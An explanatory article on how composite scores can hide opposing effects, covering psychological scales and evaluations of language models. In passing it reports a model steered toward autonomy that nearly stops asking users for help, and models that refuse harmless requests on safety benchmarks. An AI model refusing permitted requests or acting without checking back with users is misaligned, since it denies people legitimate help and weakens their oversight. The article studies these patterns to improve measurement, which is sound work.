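# How composite behavioural scores hide opposing effects, in psychological scales and in evaluations of language models

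## What a composite score is and how its parts can cancel

A composite score is a single number that combines several other scores by a fixed rule. Examples are the total on a depression questionnaire, an IQ calculated from several subtests, and the overall safety score a tester gets by averaging a language model's results on half a dozen benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The rule can be a plain average, or it can give some parts more weight than others. *Composite Variables* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2013) describes both kinds of rule for nursing researchers.

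One good reason to combine scores is that a single answer to a single question is noisy. *Assessing Change in Intervention Research* argues that pooling several measures gives a finer estimate of what an intervention has changed. Another reason is convenience. *Composite scores* (2024), a glossary entry for therapy researchers, describes an imaginary study whose investigators add up scores from separate questionnaires on depression, anxiety, panic, and work and social adjustment because people want one number. Pooling works well when the parts rise and fall together, which is why Hopkins (2019), in *Composite (or sum) scale*, recommends checking internal consistency, meaning how far the items vary together. But parts that usually move together can still diverge after a particular change.

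Developers and outside testers of language models often take an unchanged overall score to mean that behaviour has not changed. They are wrong if one behaviour has increased and another has decreased by the same amount, and users then get an assistant that behaves quite differently from the one they had before.

### The terms, in one example

Suppose a team scores an assistant on how far it acts without being told and how far it pushes back on instructions. The team writes twenty test conversations, called *items*, for each. In one item, a user asks the assistant to move a meeting to a time that clashes with the user's flight. An assistant that acts unasked will spot the clash and propose another time. A rater scores each item from 0 to 100.

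Before an update, the assistant averages 60 for acting without being told and 40 for pushing back. Afterwards it averages 70 and 30. The overall average is 50 both times.

The usual reason for treating twenty conversations as a measure of one thing is that they share a *factor*, a dimension of behaviour that researchers infer from items that vary together. If assistants that spot the flight clash also tend to act unasked in the other nineteen conversations, a single disposition plausibly lies behind all twenty. (Usage varies. In the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education, a factor is any variable that is an aspect of a concept.) *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports six factors in the step-by-step records of language models working on tasks. A model that scores high on one of them, "deliberate", spends much of each step analysing what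 it has just observed, while a model that scores low goes from one tool call to the next with little analysis.

The average over the items of one factor is a *subscale score*. The 70 and the 30 are subscale scores, and the 50 is the composite. On some items a high mark means less of the behaviour, so researchers have to reverse those marks before averaging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire for language models in which about half the direct statements are reversed in this way, and its scoring aligns every item's sign first. Without that step, items cancel within a single subscale. That clerical error is easy to fix, but factors can still cancel each other in the composite when every item is scored correctly.

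A *weight* is how much a part counts toward the composite. With equal weights, the composite stayed at 50. If the team gives acting unasked twice the weight, the composite rises from 53.3 to 56.7, and the same update looks like a small gain.

The *contrast* is the comparison the team uses the score to make, here between before and after the update. A *criterion* is an outside variable that the score is meant to predict or relate to, such as how much users trust the assistant.

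The last term, the *standardised effect* or *d*, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread. Say the marks for acting unasked have a standard deviation of 20 points and those for pushing back have one of 10. The update's ten-point rise in the first and ten-point fall in the second are then effects of +0.5 and −1.0. A team that standardised both subscales before averaging them, as the investigators in the therapy example might, would see the composite fall by a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the composite change is exactly zero therefore depends partly on the units, but the two behaviours move in opposite directions either way.

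### Three patterns that look alike

The update to the invented assistant is a simple case of *factor cancellation*, in which one change pushes two factors of the same system in opposite directions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a real example. The study altered a model's internal activations to make it more autonomous, then ran it through 50 scenarios. Tool calls that asked the user for help fell from 1.04 per scenario to 0.12 (d = −0.76), and proactive tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10 (d = +1.01). The sum of the two counts rose only from 1.34 to 2.22, because the drop in requests for help offset about half of the rise in proactive calls. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), switching from English to Chinese could likewise raise one dimension of a model's profile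 and lower another.

The parts of a composite can also cancel when no assistant changes. Suppose that users put more trust in assistants that act unasked and less in assistants that push back. Across a hundred assistants, the composite may then show no relation to trust, although each of its factors does. This is different from an update that moves the factors in opposite directions. An update that raised both factors by 10 points would raise the composite by 10 and might leave trust unchanged. An update that raised the first factor and lowered the second by the same amount would leave the composite unchanged, but both changes could raise trust if the links are causal, which a correlation does not establish.

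*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours by which an assistant can support its user's control over their own life. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that four of the six tend to go along with following instructions, while the other two, declining to make important decisions for the user and keeping social boundaries, most require the assistant to resist what the user asks. They use this difference to explain why models from the developer xAI do well on the four and worst on the two. An average over all six would probably be a poor guide to how obedient a model is, even though the separate scores are informative. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on their interpretation of one developer's profile.

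In the remaining pattern, a single measure rises in some models or languages and falls in others, and these changes are averaged together. The model or language is then a moderator, a variable that changes the direction or strength of the relationship between two others. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which in theory does not change the game. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate nevertheless ranged from 27% to 91%, mostly rising with the stakes, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative. Six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated response curves. The average cooperation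 rate across all five models changed by only 15 percentage points.

Averaging over languages does not always hide a reversal, and the scores for each language show whether it has. *BiasLab* (2026) reports bias scores on six workplace topics, averaged over twelve languages. The scores for individual languages differed in size, but on every topic all twelve had the same direction as the average.

### Dilution and true nulls

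A composite can also stay flat when its parts don't move in opposite directions. In *dilution*, one part changes, the others don't, and averaging shrinks the change. On the social-boundaries part of Sturgeon and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) scored 89.2% and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 12.7%. If the other five behaviours had held steady, the average of all six would have dropped by less than 13 points. A 12-point fall on one behaviour would have lowered the average by only 2 points.

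Dilution still leaves a small change in the composite, which a large enough sample will detect. If the effects cancel completely, the true change in the composite is zero, and more data will only bring the estimate closer to zero.

Cancellation and dilution often occur together, as they do in the cooperation data. Han and colleagues attribute the flat average to mutual cancellation. The five models' own ranges average 25 percentage points, and the pooled curve would have had the same range if every model had peaked and bottomed out at the same payoffs. Its range was 15 points. The missing 10 points can fairly be called cancellation, because they come from curves that do not rise and fall together. But Grok's own range was 64 points, and most of the drop from 64 to 15 is dilution from averaging Grok with four steadier models.

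In a *true null*, neither the overall score nor its parts change. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) reports both a true null and a partial cancellation. The task is to predict the next kind of move in a conversation, such as a question or a request, and the study measures how accuracy changes when a system has already seen labelled turns from the same conversation. Some test turns continue the previous kind of move, and others switch to a new one. For a Qwen model on a collection of task-oriented dialogues, overall accuracy changed by −0.011, with an interval from −0.033 to +0.011, and accuracy did not change on either kind of turn. On a collection of meeting transcripts, the same model's accuracy rose by 0.036, and the contributions of the two kinds of turn partly cancelled. A Mistral model showed the same partial cancellation on the meetings, and in one of its samples the interval for the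 overall change included zero, as it did for Qwen on the task-oriented dialogues. These two intervals alone don't show which result contains opposing changes.

Medicine has long dealt with this problem, because drug trials often combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns drug companies that the effect on such a composite may come mainly from its least important component, and that the composite can look favourable while a more important component gets worse. It advises examining and reporting every component. It also cautions that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, since the trial may have been too small. Similarly, even flat subscales in a language model evaluation are weak evidence of no effect unless the test was large enough to detect a change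 that matters.

### One score, different questions

Whether the parts of a composite cancel depends on the comparison being made as well as on the scale. If a different update made the invented assistant bolder all round, raising both factors by 10 points, the composite would rise by 10 and describe the change well, even though its items and weights were the same as before. Similarly, the count of all tool calls in the steering experiment is useful for estimating what the agent will cost to run, but misleading as a measure of how independently it works.

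The comparison can also be between two models, rather than one model before and after a change. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats each model's preferences as a mixture of several rankings. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings even though some of their component rankings disagree. Similar overall rankings are therefore weak evidence that two models have the same preferences.

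*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse readily do well on the first two and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, so a plain average of the three partly cancels the trait they share, the tendency to refuse. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging allowed 25 well-chosen test items to reproduce the composite's ranking of models at a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

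The reversed score shows which models are strict, but it is a poor measure of which models behave well, because it rewards them for refusing harmless requests. The plain average penalises those refusals, but it still favours blanket refusal, because two of the benchmarks reward refusing and only one penalises it. Neither version is right in general. Whether two behaviours should share a score also depends on whether the score is meant to reflect one underlying trait or is simply defined as the sum of its parts.

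### Two meanings of "agency"

Research on language models uses the word "agency" for two different things. One is the model's own disposition to act independently. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, break this down into preference rigidity (holding to the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (proceeding without constant human oversight) and goal persistence (pursuing a goal despite obstacles). They want to measure it so that regulators can cap it. Both of the invented assistant's behaviours count as agency in this sense.

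Sturgeon and colleagues use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting, and their test measures how far an assistant supports the user's agency. A high score is broadly a good sign for the user, though they discourage treating the test as a leaderboard or a target to maximise.

The same act can score well under one meaning of "agency" and badly under the other. An assistant that asks a clarifying question shows less independent operation by Boddy and Joseph's definition, which counts making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly checking back. On *HumanAgencyBench*, asking is one of the six behaviours that earn points. The steered model that almost stopped asking its user for help therefore gained agency in the first sense and very likely supported its user's agency less. An evaluator who averaged measures of both because they share a label could see no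 change in the score, since the gain and the loss could cancel.

The two are also not simply opposites, which makes the conversion harder. Another of the six behaviours is correcting a user's false statement when the user hasn't asked for a check. An assistant that does this acts on its own initiative and leaves the user better able to decide.

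## The arithmetic of cancellation

An update to a language model shifts each factor by some amount, and the composite shifts by the weighted sum of those amounts. Write the composite as S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ, where each f is a factor score and each w is its weight. If the update moves the mean of factor i by δᵢ, the mean of S moves by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₖδₖ

The weights set the rate at which positive and negative terms offset each other. In *Ratings and rankings*, a study of country and university indices, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) interpret the ratio of two weights as the amount by which one part must rise to make up for a one-point fall in the other.

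The standardised effect is the raw effect divided by the standard deviation of S. That standard deviation depends on the correlations between the factors, because a total swings more widely when its parts rise and fall together than when they vary independently. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give the general formula. If every factor has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, the variance of S is the number of factors plus all the correlations between them, with each pair counted twice. For k factors with an average correlation of r̄, this gives

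d = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

### Two factors up, two factors down

Suppose a test scores an assistant on four standardised factors: acting without being asked, persisting past obstacles, pushing back on instructions and volunteering opinions. The factors have equal weights, and each pair correlates at 0.3. An update raises the first two factors by 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations and lowers the other two by 0.4 and 0.5.

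The raw effect is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.2. The variance of the composite is 4 + 12 × 0.3 = 7.6, so its standard deviation is about 2.76, and d is 0.2 / 2.76, or about 0.07. The composite barely moved, even though all four factors moved by roughly 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized effect.

Cancellation greatly increases the sample size needed to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a team needs about 15.7/d² cases in each arm, where a case might be one run of the assistant through the whole test. That is about 63 cases per arm for d = 0.5 and about 3,000 for the composite. With 200 runs of each version, a team would very probably detect any one of the four shifts if it looked at that factor alone (the section on testing covers how to test all four together), but it would detect the shift in the composite only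 about one time in nine.

If the four factors had moved by the same amounts but all upwards, the raw effect would have been 2.0 and d would have been 0.73. About 30 cases per arm would have been enough, fewer than for any single factor. So a team that has seen a composite work well on changes of that kind has good reason to trust it for similar changes, but that reason doesn't apply to a change that moves the factors in opposite directions.

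### Relating a composite to a criterion

The same reasoning gives the correlation between a composite and a criterion Y. The covariance of a sum with Y is the sum of the separate covariances. With standardised factors and unit weights, those covariances are just the factors' correlations with the criterion, r₁ to rₖ, so

r(S, Y) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

In the earlier example of users' trust, suppose that acting unasked correlates with trust at +0.2, pushing back correlates with trust at −0.2, and the two behaviours correlate with each other at 0.5. The numerator is then zero, so the composite's correlation with trust is also zero.

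A regression that includes both factors gives a very different result. The weight for acting unasked is (0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.2)) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4. The numerator is the factor's correlation with trust minus the part due to its overlap with the other factor, and the denominator is one minus the squared correlation between the factors. The weight for pushing back is −0.4. Together, the factors explain 0.4 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−0.2) = 0.16, or 16%, of the variance in trust, while each explains 4% on its own.

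The increase from 4% to 16% occurs because assistants that act unasked also tend to push back, and users place less trust in assistants that push back. This lowers the simple correlation between acting unasked and trust, and holding pushing back constant removes this influence. Likewise, the positive link between acting unasked and trust hides part of the negative link between pushing back and trust. Statisticians call this pattern suppression.

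The difference between the two factors accounts for all 16%. When two scores have equal variances, their sum and their difference are uncorrelated, so the variance that a regression on both explains is the total of what each explains alone. Raeissi and Glasnapp (1983), in *Potential Predictive Validity Loss in Arbitrarily Weighted Psychological Construct Composites*, used this to examine two scores from a test of children's thinking style. Both combined a child's number of errors with the time taken to answer. Impulsivity was errors minus time, and efficiency was errors plus time. Raeissi and Glasnapp worked through a grid of possible correlations rather than collecting data. In one case, errors and time correlate with each other at −0.6 and each correlates with the criterion at −0.4. The impulsivity score then explains none of the variance in the criterion, and the efficiency score explains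 80% of it. A researcher who had decided beforehand to use only the impulsivity score would conclude that the test did not predict the criterion.

Costello and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, found suppression in all three of their community samples (1,487 people in total), despite its reputation as a statistical curiosity that disappears on replication. A single left–right score adds social and economic conservatism together, but controlling for either one strengthened the other's relation to outcomes such as authoritarianism and cognitive rigidity.

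### Does cancellation need a coincidence?

Four effects will almost never sum to exactly zero, but a composite becomes a poor guide long before they cancel completely.

Suppose an update shifts k factors independently, with shifts scattered around zero and a standard deviation of t. The mean of the k shifts then has a standard deviation of t/√k. With four factors and t = 0.5, a typical shift on one factor is about half a standard deviation, and a typical shift in the mean is about half that, because independent shifts partly cancel by chance. The effects in the worked example have this spread. If shifts follow a normal distribution, about one update in six would have an effect on the composite of magnitude 0.07 or less.

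The shrinkage is milder in standardised units, because averaging also narrows the spread of the composite. The standard deviation of d is t/√(1 + (k − 1)r̄), which is 0.73t for four factors correlated at 0.3 and 0.39t for twenty. If the factors are uncorrelated, it is t, so the composite is about as sensitive as one factor picked at random. Even then, the composite doesn't show how much has changed across all the factors.

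This argument assumes that the shifts centre on zero, but often they don't. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) estimated how a common class of antidepressants affected each item of a 17-item depression scale, using 5,313 patients from 24 trials. The average effect on an item was −0.20 on a log-odds scale, meaning fewer or milder symptoms, and the standard deviation of the item effects was 0.18. For a new item of the same kind, the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.58 to +0.17. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, the drugs would worsen roughly 13% of such symptoms. The total score still showed a clear benefit because most of the effects were beneficial, but it did not show how much they varied between items. About half of that variation came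 from larger effects on a six-item core of the scale.

The risk of cancellation therefore depends on the kind of change the team has made. If it improves nearly every behaviour, the improvement will be visible in the composite. But when a change improves one behaviour at the expense of another, as on the refusal benchmarks described earlier, the shifts are negatively correlated, so they are more likely to cancel than if they were independent.

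### The same dispute in causal inference

Researchers who infer causes from correlations have argued about this objection for decades. Many of their methods rely on *faithfulness*, the assumption that causal influences never cancel so exactly that two causally connected variables look independent. Anyone who takes a flat composite to mean that an update had no effect makes a very similar assumption.

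The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk too. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) writes the example as two equations, in which pregnancy is α times pill use, and thrombosis is β times pregnancy minus γ times pill use. The total effect of the pill is therefore αβ − γ. When γ equals αβ, pill use and thrombosis are uncorrelated even though the pill affects thrombosis in two ways.

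Defenders of faithfulness reply that such an exact match has probability zero, because the values of α, β and γ that satisfy it form a surface in the space of possible values, and a surface has no volume. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) accepts this argument but points out that it helps little in practice, because effects can come arbitrarily close to cancelling without doing so, and no finite sample will rule that out.

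Effects also often nearly cancel. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) simulated random causal networks of ten variables, each linked to two others on average, with link strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In about 90% of the networks, at least one correlation that should have revealed a causal connection was smaller than 0.01. That figure overstates the problem for any given pair of variables, because it counts a network if just one of very many relations is close to zero, and some relations are weak simply because a link is weak. A further simulation kept every link strength away from zero. Near-zero correlations then became much rarer in networks with only one path between any two variables, but hardly rarer in networks with many parallel paths, because strong effects along different paths still offset one another.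 A composite resembles a network with many paths, since an update affects the total through every factor at once.

The claim of zero probability also assumes that the strengths are set at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that a number drawn at random from the number line has zero chance of being a fraction, yet people meet fractions constantly. Organisms survive by keeping some internal states steady, so evolution favours balanced effects. Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's salt level varies greatly. Their cells keep a steady salt level, so the levels in the cells and the water look unrelated over the range in which the slugs live. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that such cases are probably widespread but argues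 that they differ in structure from cancelling paths, so they support the arithmetic here only by analogy.

Development teams may unintentionally create a similar pressure. If a team discards every update that lowers its overall score, the updates it keeps will include some that made one behaviour worse and another better.

*When Dependence Disappears* describes another way effects can nearly cancel, without a fine balance between separate causes. In its invented ecosystem, the effect of predators on prey growth reverses between a collapse phase and a recovery phase. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the pooled data show almost no relation. Similarly, an update that makes an assistant bolder in coding tasks and more timid in medical conversations could leave its average boldness unchanged.

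### Inconsistent mediation

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect, such as pregnancy in the thrombosis example. The total effect of a cause is its direct effect plus an indirect effect through each mediator. Each indirect effect is the cause's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. When some of these terms are positive and others negative, psychologists call the pattern *inconsistent mediation*. If the terms add up to zero, the cause has no total effect.

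MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, explain why this closely resembles the suppression calculation above. Both measure how much the relation between two variables changes when a third is added to the analysis. Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the third variable transmits the effect or only distorts the estimate.

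Published examples vary in how much of the effect cancels. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness* examines how people's awareness of disruption by AI relates to their competence in design innovation. One indirect effect, through a focus on gains, was +0.093, and another, through a focus on avoiding losses, was −0.088. Their sum was 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. The total effect was still 0.35 because almost all of it was direct.

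*The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health* reports no significant total effect among older adults and attributes this to direct and indirect paths that work in opposite directions. The evidence for the direct paths is weak. Physical access to technology had a direct effect of −0.49 on depressive symptoms, with an interval from −0.99 to +0.01, and the direct effects of usage and motivation were no clearer. These results are consistent with cancellation, but also with direct effects too small to matter.

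A composite follows the same formula, with the weights in place of the mediators' effects on the outcome and no direct effect. If the pill's effects on thrombosis balance, the patient's overall risk is actually unchanged, but when a composite stays at zero, the balance depends on weights that somebody chose.

### Weights, spread and scoring direction

The same update can raise or lower the composite depending on how the factors are weighted. In the four-factor example, the rises add up to 1.1 and the falls to 0.9. If the team gives the two falling factors about 22% more weight than the others, the raw effect is zero. If it gives them more weight than that, the composite falls.

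| Weights on the four factors | Raw effect | Standard deviation of composite | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.2 | 2.76 | +0.07 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | +1.3 | 4.22 | +0.31 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | −0.7 | 4.22 | −0.17 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | −0.3 | 3.52 | −0.09 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | +2.0 | 1.67 | +1.20 |

A team can end up with the weights 1, 1, 1, 2 without choosing them. Suppose it averages raw marks from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 on the fourth factor and 10 on each of the others. A fall of half a standard deviation is then 10 points on the fourth factor but only 5 on any other. The raw shifts are +6, +5, −4 and −10, so the plain average goes down.

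Paruolo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a university dean rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1 and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the ratings and the others for one ninth each. (The paper mistakenly gives the smaller share as 1/63.) Standardising the scores removes that imbalance but can leave another. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, teaching and administration each share about 66% of their variance with the rating, against 23% for publications.

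Beauducel and Kock's remedy uses the correlations to adjust the weights until each part contributes exactly the intended share, but it isn't designed to prevent cancellation. In the four-factor example all the correlations are equal, so the adjusted composite ranks every case as the plain one does, and d is still 0.07.

In the last row of the table, reversing two signs raises the effect from 0.07 to 1.20, because the composite becomes a contrast between the rising pair and the falling pair. This score would be legitimate if the team had a reason, before seeing the results, to expect the two pairs to move in opposite directions. If the team chose the signs after seeing the results, noise alone could produce a large effect.

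Reversed signs can also come from the clerical error described earlier, when a team forgets to reverse an item's marks. Suppose a subscale has ten items and an update raises the behaviour each one measures by 0.4 standard deviations. If the scoring key has one item backwards, the average shift drops to 0.32. If five items are backwards, it drops to zero, and the effects falsely appear to cancel.

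### Why internal consistency gives no protection

Checking internal consistency is a good way to catch scoring mistakes. The usual measure, alpha, rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. If the ten items above correlate at 0.4, alpha is 0.87. Scoring one item backwards lowers it to 0.76, and scoring five backwards makes it negative, which no researcher is likely to overlook.

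Real cancellation leaves no such trace. Alpha depends only on how items vary together across the scored cases, while the effect of an update depends on how far the means move. Adding a constant to every score on a factor changes no correlation, so alpha can be the same before and after an update that raises two factors and lowers two others. Schoolchildren who read well tend to be good at arithmetic too, so a test of both would have a respectable alpha. Yet a school that moves five hours a week from arithmetic to reading can still expect reading marks to rise and arithmetic marks to fall.

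A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures one thing. Suppose each factor in the four-factor example has ten items, which correlate at 0.4 with items of the same factor and at 0.12 with the rest. The underlying factors then correlate at only 0.3, as before, yet alpha for all forty items is 0.90. Most researchers would accept that figure without further checks. The section on sycophancy scores describes a real scale that has both a high alpha and opposing facets.

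Stronger correlations between the factors make cancellation harder to detect. They widen the spread of the composite, so the same raw effect is smaller relative to that spread. In the worked example, the update's effect on the composite would have been 0.10 with uncorrelated factors and 0.06 with correlations of 0.6. In the suppression example, the factors together explain 16% of the variance in trust at a correlation of 0.5, and would have explained 8% if they were uncorrelated. The composite explains none of this variance in either case.

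## Opposing factors in personality and clinical scales

The best-documented human case of opposing factors concerns psychopathy and anxiety. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include guiltless lying and manipulation, a lack of empathy and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose account shaped the modern concept, also listed a lack of nervousness. If he was right, people with high psychopathy scores should be low in negative emotionality, the tendency to feel anxious, sad or angry, but studies have found only a weak link. Hicks and Patrick (2006) suggested in *Psychopathy and Negative Emotionality* that the link looks weak because both traits have several parts.

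### Two halves of a psychopathy score

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised is the standard instrument for measuring psychopathy. An interviewer who has also read the person's file rates 20 items from 0 to 2, and most of the items belong to one of two factors. The *interpersonal* factor (Factor 1) covers charm, grandiosity, callousness and lack of guilt. The *antisocial* factor (Factor 2) covers impulsivity, irresponsibility and a need for stimulation. Offenders who score high on one factor tend to score high on the other.

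Hicks and Patrick examined each factor of psychopathy while holding the other constant. The interpersonal factor was then associated with less distress, fear and anger, and the antisocial factor with more, according to the summary by Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) in *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*. This is the suppression pattern from the previous section, with psychopathy in place of the invented assistant and negative emotionality in place of users' trust.

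*The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) gives coefficients from before and after this step for 696 men in a minimum-security prison, where the two factors correlated at 0.50. The table shows four of the paper's outcomes. Each coefficient is the change in the outcome, in points, associated with a one-point increase in the factor.

| Outcome | Interpersonal factor alone | Interpersonal, with antisocial held constant | Antisocial factor alone | Antisocial, with interpersonal held constant |
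|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.044 | −0.186 | +0.191 | +0.285 |
| Stress immunity | +0.149 | +0.251 | −0.075 | −0.203 |
| Fearlessness | +0.188 | −0.294 | +0.812 | +0.961 |
| Reactive aggression | +0.185 | −0.364 | +0.990 | +1.130 |

The row for neuroticism, which is close to negative emotionality, shows the suppression clearly. The interpersonal factor is almost unrelated to neuroticism, but its coefficient is four times as large when the antisocial factor is held constant. The coefficients also imply that the two factors have about the same spread, so a plain sum of them would correlate with neuroticism less than half as strongly as the antisocial factor does alone. A regression on both factors would explain nearly nine times as much of the variance in neuroticism as the sum would.

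### What is left when the overlap is gone

Lynam and colleagues published these figures as a warning about *partialling*, which means removing from one score whatever it shares with another. They object that nobody knows exactly what the remaining score measures.

Partialling typically removes reliable variance from a score, so measurement error makes up more of what remains. When two scales correlate at 0.50 and each has a reliability of 0.80, the partialled score still correlates at 0.87 with the original, but its reliability falls to 0.73. If the scales correlate at 0.75 instead, reliability falls to 0.54.

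The meaning of the score can change much more than that. Lynam and colleagues compared how each factor related to 16 other scales before and after partialling, using an index that equals 1 when the two profiles are identical. The antisocial factor hardly changed, at 0.98, but the interpersonal factor scored 0.20. The table shows part of the reason. Before partialling, men with high interpersonal scores were somewhat more fearless and more prone to reactive aggression, meaning aggression in response to provocation. Afterwards, both relations had reversed. The partialled score is therefore associated with calm under stress, as Cleckley's account would suggest, but also with *less* fearlessness, which is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a psychopath. Researchers who conclude that the interpersonal traits of psychopathy protect people from anxiety are describing this partialled score.

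A starker example is a questionnaire on aggression that 332 of the men filled in. It has one scale for reactive aggression and another for proactive aggression, such as using force to get money. The two scales correlated at 0.80, and their profiles were almost identical (0.98) before partialling but had almost nothing in common (0.02) afterward. Each original scale was more like the other original scale than like its own partialled version.

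Lynam and colleagues accept partialling when the aim is only prediction. They cite a classic study of pilots, in which a test of mechanical ability predicted performance better once a test of verbal ability was added, because the verbal test corrected for the reading skill candidates needed to follow the mechanical test's instructions. It is fairly obvious what was removed in this case, which is usually not true with two broad personality factors. *Perils of partialing redux* (2017) makes the same criticism of research on the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues returned to the subject in *The questionable practice of partialing to refine scores* (2023).

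The objection is serious for the checklist, because the interpersonal factor's link to low neuroticism is very weak without partialling. It does not apply when two factors' raw correlations with a criterion already have opposite signs. It also does not apply when a team compares an assistant's subscale means before and after an update, since that comparison involves no partialling.

### Opposite signs in the raw correlations

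Sörman, Nilsonne and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability and Construct Validity of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised*, found a case of this kind. They gave a Swedish translation of the 154-item inventory to 227 people outside the criminal justice system. Researchers often group seven of its eight subscales into two factors. Fearless Dominance combines social influence, fearlessness and stress immunity. Self-Centered Impulsivity combines egocentricity, rebelliousness, blaming others and a lack of planning.

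About 160 of the participants also completed a measure of trait anxiety, which is how anxious a person generally is. Without statistical controls, Fearless Dominance correlated with trait anxiety at −0.21 and Self-Centered Impulsivity at +0.54. The two factors correlated with each other at +0.26.

Sörman and colleagues report no correlation between the total score and anxiety, but the formula from the previous section gives the figure for an equally weighted sum of the two standardised factors:

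(0.54 − 0.21) / √(2 + 2 × 0.26) = 0.21

The sum of the two factors would explain about 4% of the variance in trait anxiety. Self-Centered Impulsivity alone explains 29%, and a regression on both factors would explain about 42%. A researcher who had only the sum would conclude that psychopathic traits have a weak positive link with anxiety, which describes neither factor well.

For perspective-taking, the tendency to see things from another person's point of view, the cancellation is almost exact. The correlations were +0.22 for Fearless Dominance and −0.21 for Self-Centered Impulsivity. The sum would correlate at less than 0.01, while the two factors together would explain about 12% of the variance. (The inventory's full total would probably do worse than zero here, because it also includes a coldheartedness subscale, which correlated with perspective-taking at −0.36.)

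The two factors may not be real groupings. Sörman and colleagues tried four models of the inventory's factor structure on their data; two failed to converge and the other two fitted badly. The fearlessness subscale correlated at 0.46 with rebelliousness, which belongs to the other factor, and at only 0.29 and 0.35 with the subscales in its own. Some of the relation to anxiety is also built into the items. One item on the stress immunity subscale asks whether the person can stay calm in situations that would make many others panic, so we would expect people who agree with it to be less anxious. Even with these problems, the total score combines parts that relate to anxiety in opposite ways.

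### Has the pattern held up?

Gillespie and colleagues tested for the same pattern with a different questionnaire. In 285 students, 87% of them women, egocentric and antisocial traits predicted trait anxiety in opposite directions when both were in the regression. An increase of one standard deviation in egocentric traits was associated with a 2.0-point decrease in anxiety score, and the same increase in antisocial traits with a 4.4-point increase, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 10. The same opposition appeared in a sample of violent offenders. But callous traits, which the questionnaire scores separately, did not predict trait anxiety in the students, which fits poorly with the idea that emotional coldness keeps psychopathic people calm.

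*Multi-method Assessment of Psychopathy in Relation to Factors of Internalizing and Externalizing* (Blonigen, Patrick and colleagues, 2010) examines whether differences in how researchers assess psychopathy explain some of the disagreement between studies. In a large sample of offenders, interviews and questionnaires gave similar results for anxiety and depression once the researchers accounted for suppression.

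*The impact of psychopathic traits on anxiety-related behaviors* (Voulgaris, Biedermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier meta-analysis by Karen Derefinko, in which anxiety had a negligible relation to total psychopathy scores, a negative relation to the interpersonal factor and a positive relation to the antisocial factor.

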